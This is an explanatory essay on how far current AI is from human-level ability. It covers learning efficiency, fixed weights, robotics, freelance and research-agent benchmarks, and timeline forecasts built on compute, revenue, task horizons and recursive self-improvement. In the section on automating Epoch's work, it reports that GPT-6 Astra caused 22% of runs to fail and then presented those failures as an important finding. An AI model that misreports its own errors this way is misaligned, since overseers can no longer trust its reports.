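Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who heard or read 30,000 words a day for thirty years would take in about 330 million words, so the model got more than 30,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because the model learned far more facts than any one person knows, and because people also learn from what they see and touch, which a word count leaves out.

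The gap in the amount of practice needed can be just as large. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a sceptical essay from November 2025, uses the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. AlphaStar first learned to imitate a large collection of human games. Its first victories followed 200 years of practice, but by the essay's account it took 60,000 years of play against itself to reach Grandmaster, the game's top league. The essay generously assumes that a professional plays 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years of play. Even on that assumption, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. If a professional needs 10,000 hours, the ratio is about 50,000.

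But a new StarCraft player can already see, plan and use a mouse, and knows what a soldier or a wall is. AlphaStar had to learn the game without any of that background. It is fairer to compare how quickly people and models learn something new after the model's general training is over, and models have improved at this. With the right harness, GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people. A model that learned very inefficiently during training can therefore learn quite efficiently afterwards, at least in small games with fixed rules.

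The essay is more persuasive about work that leaves no public record. Recordings of therapy sessions and closed-door negotiations are rarely published, because they are private. If a model needs a thousand times as many examples as a trainee, there are too few public examples to train it. Genewein and colleagues expect self-generated practice to ease the shortage of text. This works well in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to see how it would work in therapy, because a simulated patient is only as realistic as the model playing the part.

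A later result has also weakened the essay's argument that language models had never produced a single correct and original idea in any field. Eleven months after the essay, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had very probably refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Why models stop learning once people start using them

A model's parameters, or weights, normally stay fixed after its developer releases it, partly because new training tends to damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so adjusting them to process one company's invoices may make the model worse at French grammar.

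Developers also have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. Millions of people share one set of weights, so anything the model learned from one customer, including confidential information, could reach all the others. Giving every customer a separate set would prevent this but take much more memory. Developers also test a model's safety before they release it, and they would have to repeat those tests whenever the weights changed.

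AlphaStar illustrates how fixed weights can put a program at a disadvantage. Some leading players suspect that its results levelled off because the Grandmaster league has only about 200 members in each region, so opponents played it often enough to learn its weaknesses, while it learned nothing about theirs. The evidence is anecdotal, but the reasoning is sound. According to the essay, such a program should do well in a match of five games in one sitting but lose a match of a hundred games spread over a month.

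The usual remedy is to give the model a memory outside its weights, such as notes or a searchable record of earlier work. If an employee reads and hears 30,000 words a day, a model that can take in a million tokens at once, about 750,000 words, can hold 25 days of that material. After that, the model has to condense its notes or look things up, and it may miss details that turn out to matter. Notes also preserve facts better than skills, since reading about someone else's violin lessons doesn't teach you to play.

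Researchers are also trying to let models update their own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a small model rewrite a passage as study material and then trained it on the result. They tested it with questions about the passage, which it could no longer see. The model answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47% when its own study material was added. But as they trained the model on one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

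Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve at a hard task by attempting it. The results suggested that models struggle to learn from experience. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, because Astra came out two months later and working out the rules of a small puzzle is different from improving at a complicated game over many attempts.

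Sceptics see fixed weights and forgetting as signs that a basic method is missing. Optimists expect longer memories and better note-taking to do most of what continual learning does for people, with developers adding lasting lessons in the next round of training. A company could test these views by giving a model and several new employees the same job for six months, letting the model keep unlimited notes, and then giving them all unfamiliar cases. If the model had improved as much as the employees, memory tools would be enough for that job. If it had stopped improving after the first few weeks while the employees kept getting better, better notes alone would probably not help much.

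### Moravec's paradox and the progress of robots

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing or moving. Tasks that are easy for people are often very hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec attributed this to evolution. Sight and movement have been evolving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. The older skills feel effortless because we aren't aware of the work they involve, but a programmer who tries to reproduce them has to discover all of it.

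Developers now train robots instead of writing every rule by hand, but training needs examples. The web is full of text but contains almost no record of how firmly to hold a wet glass. Robots have to gather such data in real time. If AlphaStar's 60,000 years of practice had involved real objects, 10,000 robots working day and night would have needed six years. Simulation is faster, but cloth, liquids and friction are hard to simulate accurately.

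Success rates depend heavily on the conditions. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, competitors' software controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 50 long household tasks. The organisers supplied about 200 human demonstrations of each task. The winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

Real robots have done better on a few chosen jobs. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, letting the robots practise while people corrected their mistakes roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. These were jobs the robots had practised, and developers have had a year to improve on both results.

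A sceptic would say that a teenager can learn to load a dishwasher without 200 demonstrations, so robots must lack a method for learning from a few. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* similarly claims that models can't learn from video nearly as well as from text and that more computing won't fix this. An optimist would point to the gains robots have made from practice and expect much larger ones when thousands of them share their experience. To test this, researchers could put a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, give it a job it has never practised and count its attempts before it succeeds reliably. If that number keeps falling as the shared experience grows, robots lacked practice. If they improve only at the jobs they have practised, they need a better way to learn.

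Manual skill lies outside the target, but seeing and understanding space are partly mental abilities, and plenty of office work depends on them.

### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI can complete paid work that freelancers have already done, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. It covers 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

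*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, the best result was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| System | Spending limit per project | Projects at professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch | $30 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% |
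| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% |

Better test conditions probably account for some of the rise. In the later tests, each model had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The three newest models shared these conditions, so the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress in the models themselves. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but its tokens also cost more.

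Any client would notice many of the failures. At launch, Scale Labs classed 46% of the failed projects as poor in quality and 36% as incomplete, with some projects in more than one category. Some projects showed a house whose design changed from one view to the next. GPT-5.5 later submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

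AI also had trouble judging the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, which takes the same computer skills the models lack when they do the work.

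Projects that took people longer were no harder for the models, so a time horizon has no clear meaning for these projects. The models still could not transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a professional can do quickly. But they finished some digital art and programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours. Both failed tasks depend on hearing or seeing things as they happen, so Moravec's paradox seems to apply to work on a screen as well.

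The 84% failure rate is a poor measure of the distance to human-level AI. Few adults can animate an advertisement or draw up an architect's floor plan, so the median person would fail most of these projects too. On the other hand, a system could score 100% and still be unable to run a freelancer's business, because the index covers separate projects rather than whole jobs. It leaves out work that involves talking to clients and work whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

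OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that projects on Upwork involving AI had larger budgets and more hours than others. This reflects what clients want to buy, and AI may well be creating work for freelancers while taking over parts of their work.

### Research without a scoring program

AI research combines tasks that a program can score, such as making a model train faster, with decisions that it can't, such as when to give up on an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested both together in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents couldn't find the answers online. They had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional money for graphics processors.

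The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only human help was fixing a bug in the harness, extending the deadline by a day and asking for a more readable draft. Before the test, eleven collaborators answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine expected that they would.

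The original authors then graded the papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. One got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

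The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections that the human authors raised later. A person might have responded by starting again with better data, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews to train better AI researchers, since the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether the reviewer could tell good research from bad or would have rejected any paper.

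This was a small test, with two papers and five runs, including pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had already argued that AI is a normal technology, both took part, though the team published the reviews and most of the records. The papers were not borderline cases, on which reviewers often disagree, and a repeat on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness produced nearly all the same failures. The bar was also far above the median person, who could not write a NeurIPS paper, though giving up too early and ignoring an unspent budget are more ordinary faults.

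*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found a similar weakness when newer models tried Epoch AI's own work, such as data analysis, graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the text-length limit too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

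The models were better at clearly defined work. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step. A job can change a lot, one task at a time, before a machine can do all of it.

### How much help the agents still need

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human researchers worked.

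But over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which the agents succeeded had needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, when the agents succeeded at 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% of them without help. An AI classifier produced the success rates, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

The intervention figure is hard to interpret without knowing what people did. They may have answered quick questions, as they would for any new employee, or they may have had to keep watching the agents to notice when one had spent three hours on the wrong problem. High-level planning made up very little of the text the agents produced, which suggests that people were still deciding what to do.

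### More code but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose writing code takes a share f of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%), and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

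1 ÷ (1 − f + f/2.8)

If f is 36%, the result is 1.3, which matches the rise of 30%. Even if writing code took no time, releases could rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. The real figures may not fit together so neatly, since 180% is the top of a range and some of the extra activity may be code that nobody needed.

The shortfall is partly due to companies taking time to change how they work and to limited demand for new apps. But if programmers are spending the time they save on checking code they can't trust, it also reflects a gap in the models' ability.

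### Missing methods or missing practice

The evidence from whole jobs fits two explanations. Current methods may lack something basic, or models may need more practice, better tools or more context.

| Gap | Sceptic's reading | Optimist's reading | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects | Models can't tell when work is good enough | More training with professional software will fix it | Whether success also rises in kinds of work that developers have not trained models to do |
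| Open-ended research | No known method teaches a model when to abandon an idea | Models can learn this from expert and AI reviews | Whether agents trained on reviews in one field write acceptable papers in another |
| Help on long tasks | Agents lose sight of the purpose of the work | Agents lack background that colleagues know | Whether interventions become rare once agents can read the team's messages and notes |
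| Software releases | Models write code but can't decide what is worth building | People have yet to hand over testing and review | Whether releases and downloads catch up when agents do those steps too |

On freelance projects, the optimists have the better evidence so far. The best success rate rose sixfold in less than eight months without any obvious change in the basic method, although it started very low. The research results are more favourable to the sceptics, because the agents made poor use of the money, time and accurate criticism they were given. But those agents ran on mid-2026 models, and the test covers only one point in time, so it can't show a trend. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those models still abandon good ideas after a few hours, despite their much higher scores on other tests, it will be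 harder to attribute the problem to a lack of scale.

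## Turning the gap into years

To turn a list of gaps into a date, a forecaster picks a quantity that is growing, decides how much of it human-level AI would need and works out how long the growth will take, as with the millionfold increase in effective compute. Forecasters have applied this method to computing power, revenue and the length of tasks. They disagree about the growth rate, the target and whether the quantity measures ability at all.

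### Measuring the distance in brains

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and when a developer could afford it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes her method. Training GPT-3, the leading model of the time, had taken about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra couldn't directly measure how much more a human-level system would need, so she made several guesses from biology. Some were based on the computation in one human brain, with different assumptions about how far ahead the system had to plan. Another was based on all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. She compared a weighted average of these guesses with the expected growth in effective compute and arrived at a median date of about 2053.

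Cotra's growth rate was much too low. She and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but John Crox later checked this against Epoch AI's data and found growth of about 10.7-fold. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already found many of the improvements, and then assumed even slower progress than the study found. She had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

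If human-level AI needed twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, the wait from 2020 would be about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher. Davidson's version of the model, which also includes AI speeding up research, originally gave a median of 2043 and gives 2030 with the corrected figures.

That doesn't make 2030 a reliable date. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the hard part is estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra's estimate is seriously wrong. Nobody can check an estimate of that total until someone builds AGI, so a forecaster could get every growth rate right and still use the wrong total.

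The economist David Roodman had also objected in 2020 that Cotra was averaging frameworks that contradict one another, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. The objection was sound but made little difference to the date. The Astral Codex Ten essay finds that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, and that the most plausible guess alone gives almost the same answer. Cotra's overconfidence mattered more. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research noted that her model used single values for important growth rates where it should have used ranges. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

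Erdil's 2025 calculation concerns running AI rather than training it. He expects AI workers to need at least as much computation, at first, as the brains of the people they replace. His reason is Moravec's paradox. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he writes, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at longer jobs such as online research. As machines take on work that suits the human brain better, he expects their advantage to keep shrinking. His calculation runs as follows:

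1. In 20 years, if chips keep improving at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP.
2. Spending of $10 trillion a year would therefore buy 3 × 10^33 FLOP a year, or about 10^26 FLOP/s.
3. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the world's eight billion brains together perform about 10^25.
4. Data centres would then have about ten times the computing power of all human brains, which he considers a natural point for AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance.

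Growing from his figure of 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s for Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 to 10^26 in 2045 would require growth of only about 1.7-fold a year. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the installed stock has grown at that rate too, it is now about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s and would reach 10^26 around the start of 2036 instead of 2045.

The result also depends on how much a brain computes. The table shows how long the stock would take to match the combined computing power of all human brains, first at its recent growth rate and then at 1.5-fold a year, roughly the growth better chips would provide if spending stayed level.

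| FLOP/s per brain | Brains that today's stock could match | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2.5 billion | 1.3 | 3 |
| 10^15 | 25 million | 6 | 14 |
| 10^17 | 250,000 | 11 | 26 |

All three estimates of the brain's computing power are defensible, so this method can give anything from about a year to a quarter of a century. That range is also for the whole economy, which means eight billion brains' worth of computing, while a single human-level system needs only one brain's worth. One H100 chip already provides 10^15 FLOP/s, and a hundred would cover even the highest estimate. If the estimates are roughly right, developers already have enough hardware to run a human-level system but lack the trained program, and this calculation can't be used to predict when they will have it.

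### Following the money

Erdil puts more weight on revenue, since no benchmark measures how much remote work AI could take over. Jobs that Americans can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests a world total of $30 trillion, and he lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have a smaller share of such jobs. From the growth rate he saw in April 2025, he estimated that Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years.

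Erdil did not expect that growth to last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has since doubled at most twice, after adjusting for inflation. He therefore assumed that Nvidia's growth rate would fall by about 30% each time its revenue doubled. This gave him a median of roughly twenty years until the full automation of remote work, with about a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

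So far the slowdown hasn't come. In November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Since revenue had doubled, Erdil's rule implies that the quarterly growth rate should have fallen by about 30% over the year. Revenue rose by an average of 19% a quarter up to July and by 20% in the latest quarter. Erdil also considered a more pessimistic trend in which annualised revenue rises by a constant $20 billion each quarter, but it rose by about $78 billion in the latest one.

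One good year doesn't rule out a later slowdown, since internet companies had ten good years before they slowed. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia earns about $463 billion a year, and it would have to earn about 43 times as much to reach $20 trillion.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling of revenue | Years to $20 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2032 |
| 10% | 7 | 2034 |
| 30%, Erdil's assumption | 16 | 2043 |
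| 50%, equal increases in dollars each year | 60 | 2086 |

Erdil's forecast that full automation is decades away depends on a substantial slowdown. On these numbers, the wait is seven years with a 10% fall per doubling and about ten with a 20% fall, so he is wrong that any slowdown would put full automation decades away and that the exact figure of 30% therefore doesn't matter. The only evidence for a substantial slowdown is what happened in other industries.

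The choice of Nvidia is also open to question. In a comment under Sharmake's repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objects that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI rather than the work AI produces. Another reply attributes much of the growth to chip factories switching from other customers to AI companies, which they can do only once. The commenter expects the rapid growth to end between 2027 and 2033.

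AI companies' own revenue is closer to a measure of output, and its growth has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total growth would speed up even if each company kept growing at the same rate.

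These figures weaken another of Erdil's arguments. In 2025 he calculated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100's worth of computing, close to the world's economic output per person, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT's release. He reasoned that revenue per chip should have been rising if machines were about to surpass workers. Since then, the leading companies' revenue has grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing. But these companies have also taken a larger share of that supply, so their revenue per chip has grown less than this comparison implies.

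The $20 trillion threshold is the weakest part of the method. It assumes that Nvidia will earn as much from its chips as remote workers now earn in wages. If AI could do the same work for a tenth of the price, the threshold would be $2 trillion, which Nvidia would reach in about two years without a slowdown and about three with Erdil's. Nvidia could also pass $2 trillion while AI still needed people to check everything it did. Revenue depends on prices, competition and demand as well as on what AI can do, so reaching either figure would not show that human-level AI had arrived.

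Erdil has shortened his forecast as evidence has come in. In a recorded discussion with Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, he said he expected a system that could do any remote job in about 30 years, down from about 40 in late 2023. He had underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, thinking they might need ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion. Barnett, whose median for the key abilities was 10 to 15 years, asked why someone who kept shortening his forecast shouldn't make all the expected cuts at once.

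Erdil replied that the abilities improving fastest were the wrong ones to extrapolate from, and he used chess to explain why. Machines needed about 100,000 times as much computing and software progress combined to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. People's brains differ far less than that, so evolution can't have optimized them much for chess. By the same reasoning, abilities that nearly everyone has, such as adapting a plan when circumstances change, are probably the ones evolution refined most and the hardest for machines to match. A forecaster who extends the trend in mathematics is therefore using the rate of progress on one kind of ability to estimate how long another kind will take.

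### Extending the trend in task length

Time horizons give much earlier dates. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people at least 16 hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times as long, or almost exactly seven doublings. METR's data have supported doubling times of 89 days (since 2024), about four months (a common later estimate) and seven months (the original long-run trend). At those rates, a one-year horizon would take 1.7, 2.3 or 4.1 years to reach from May 2026, so it would arrive between early 2028 and the middle of 2030.

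A stricter starting point adds less time than one might expect. The second row below uses the same model's 80% horizon. The third uses Naam's estimate that the 80% horizon for real research tasks at OpenAI is 16 minutes.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Years at 89 days | Years at 4 months | Years at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 hours 6 minutes, 80% success | 9.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
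| 16 minutes, 80% success on real work | 12.9 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 7.5 |

If the trend holds, even a sixtyfold disagreement about today's models changes the date by less than four years. More importantly, Naam claims that the trend doesn't hold outside benchmarks. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters predicted from METR's chart.

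OpenAI's success rates on research tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to the March and October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every 18 months or so, because the agents gained most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve.

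At those rates, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about four years and the 80% horizon in about twenty. The same measurements support both sides of the dispute, depending on how reliable a system has to be. The twenty-year figure is uncertain because the fit uses only two points for each month and extrapolates to tasks much shorter than any it includes. Researchers may also have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, anyone who predicts reliable year-long work from a 50% trend assumes that reliability will keep up, which it hasn't done in these data.

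The extrapolation also ignores any change in what drives the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it cheaply. This slowdown would change the date only modestly. Seven doublings would take 3.3 years if each took four months for one more year and seven months after that. The essay still gives a median of three years to AGI.

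A greater difficulty is that the tasks come mostly from software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the use of the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, since it measures software engineering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the clearest speed-up on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure, on which models had no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data to compare it with. If the fast trend applies only to checkable work, AI may reach a year-long horizon on that work while its judgement improves at a slower rate that nobody has measured.

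A year-long job is also more than 125 tasks of 16 hours placed end to end. An employee in December uses what she learned in March, while a model with fixed parameters has only its notes. However, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces, and that firms finish them even though staff come and go. It reports the AI Futures Project's guess that AI could begin to improve itself in earnest with horizons of a few weeks to a few months. A working month is only 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, which would take between ten months and two years at METR's rates. A typical adult would also fail almost all of these software tasks, whatever their length. A one-year horizon could therefore come well after human-level AI if learning and common sense turn out to be easy, or well before it if they don't.

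### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities, instead of extending a trend. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They were forecasting AI that could do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at or below human cost.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above it |
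|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for each human equivalent | 16% |
| Firms build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
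| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. No single step looks hopeless, but ten moderately uncertain steps leave very little.

This arithmetic is valid only if each probability takes the earlier successes into account. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

A forecaster who uses the plain probability of B treats A and B as independent. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the plan has about a 3% chance of succeeding. If all five depend entirely on one unknown fact, such as whether current methods can be extended to every kind of thinking, they succeed or fail together, and the plan has a 50% chance.

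Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this and stated each probability as conditional on the steps before it. But it is hard to imagine fully a world in which those earlier steps have succeeded. By the fifth step, researchers have invented AGI that learns faster than people and runs for less than $25 an hour, and firms are building capable robots in large numbers. Investors in that world would pay for chip factories and power stations on a scale that was hard to picture in 2023. A forecaster who still has today's world partly in mind will set the later probabilities too low, and each error lowers the product. If each of the ten probabilities moved a third of the way towards certainty, the product would rise from 0.4% to about 5%.

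Links can also work the other way. Rapid progress might make strict regulation more likely, which would justify a lower figure for that step. Anthropic's chief executive has already called for a slower pace, and a forecast that only extends trends doesn't account for a decision to slow down.

Changing the target matters even more. Human-level AI doesn't require robots or a huge expansion of chip production, and it can cost more than $25 an hour. Without those three steps, the remaining probabilities multiply to about 9%. Human-level AI also doesn't have to learn faster than people, and dropping that step too gives about 23%. Both results are approximate, because the later probabilities assumed that all the earlier steps had succeeded. But they show that most of the pessimism in the 0.4% concerned the economy rather than AI's capabilities.

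A list of required steps also tends to leave out alternative routes. Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's dates partly for this reason. He argued that human-level AI could come early because deep learning worked sooner than expected, or because people looking for something better found it. To be confident of a long wait, a forecaster has to expect every route to fail. But those failures may be linked, for example if all the routes need a kind of learning that nobody understands. Multiplying their separate chances of failure would then underestimate the chance of a long wait.

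### If AI speeds up its own development

Forecasts of a long wait usually assume that people will do the remaining research at about their present speed. The main reply is that AI will do more and more of that research. Each improvement in AI would then speed up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

Whether this leads to a sudden jump depends on how the time for each improvement changes. Suppose the first doubling of some ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and any number of doublings would fit within five. If each takes 20% more time, because the easy ideas have been used up, ten doublings take about 26 years. Even in this second case, AI can be helping a great deal, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty. Genewein and colleagues call the first case hyperbolic growth.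 They expect any real system to meet obstacles before its growth becomes infinite, so that growth follows an S-curve, but say that nobody knows where those obstacles lie.

Erdil expects the obstacles to come early, for three reasons. A researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so it may be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. Research also needs experiments, and a million extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips and data. And many of the best software improvements work only at large scale, so they might stop coming if the supply of computing stopped growing. He sees about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing no more than doubles. He admits that his arguments aren't very strong, and thinks such a speed-up is about as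 likely as not if they're wrong.

An older essay, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, goes further and concludes that AI will level off at about the ability of a brilliant person who knows everything people have written. It argues that one constraint is enough to prevent explosive growth, so anyone who predicts such growth has to deny every constraint. But the constraint also has to take effect soon enough. One reply to the essay accepts that progress will follow an S-curve but expects it to flatten far above the human level.

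The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to data about training and computing, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. They estimated that by October the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in computing did not explain it.

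If this is right, it counts against Erdil, who did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. But it is far short of the tenfold jump he considered unlikely, and Anthropic's computing supply was growing quickly at the same time.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even before the cuts, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

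Naam instead attributes some of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with competitors, which is easier than moving the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much was due to AI. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's confidence about computing, and the evidence that might resolve the disagreement is confidential.

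In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concludes the opposite, that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck to stop it. He concedes that the public models alone could also fit a pattern of one sudden improvement with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The case for acceleration depends on models that only insiders have used. METR reported seeing no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data for the next twelve months, but Infobae notes that the evaluators changed their minds about this several times and have no confidence in the conclusion.

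Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, as rated by the company's own models. Even if that 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone on as before, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead, and staff told METR that most of the help was of this kind.

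Large increases in code can mislead too, as the figures on software releases suggested. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if AI greatly reduces the work of coding, a company can test more ideas but may find good ones no more often than before. If coding were half the work behind every experiment, eliminating it could at most double the number of experiments. Any further increase in code would go into less valuable work. Kwa says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

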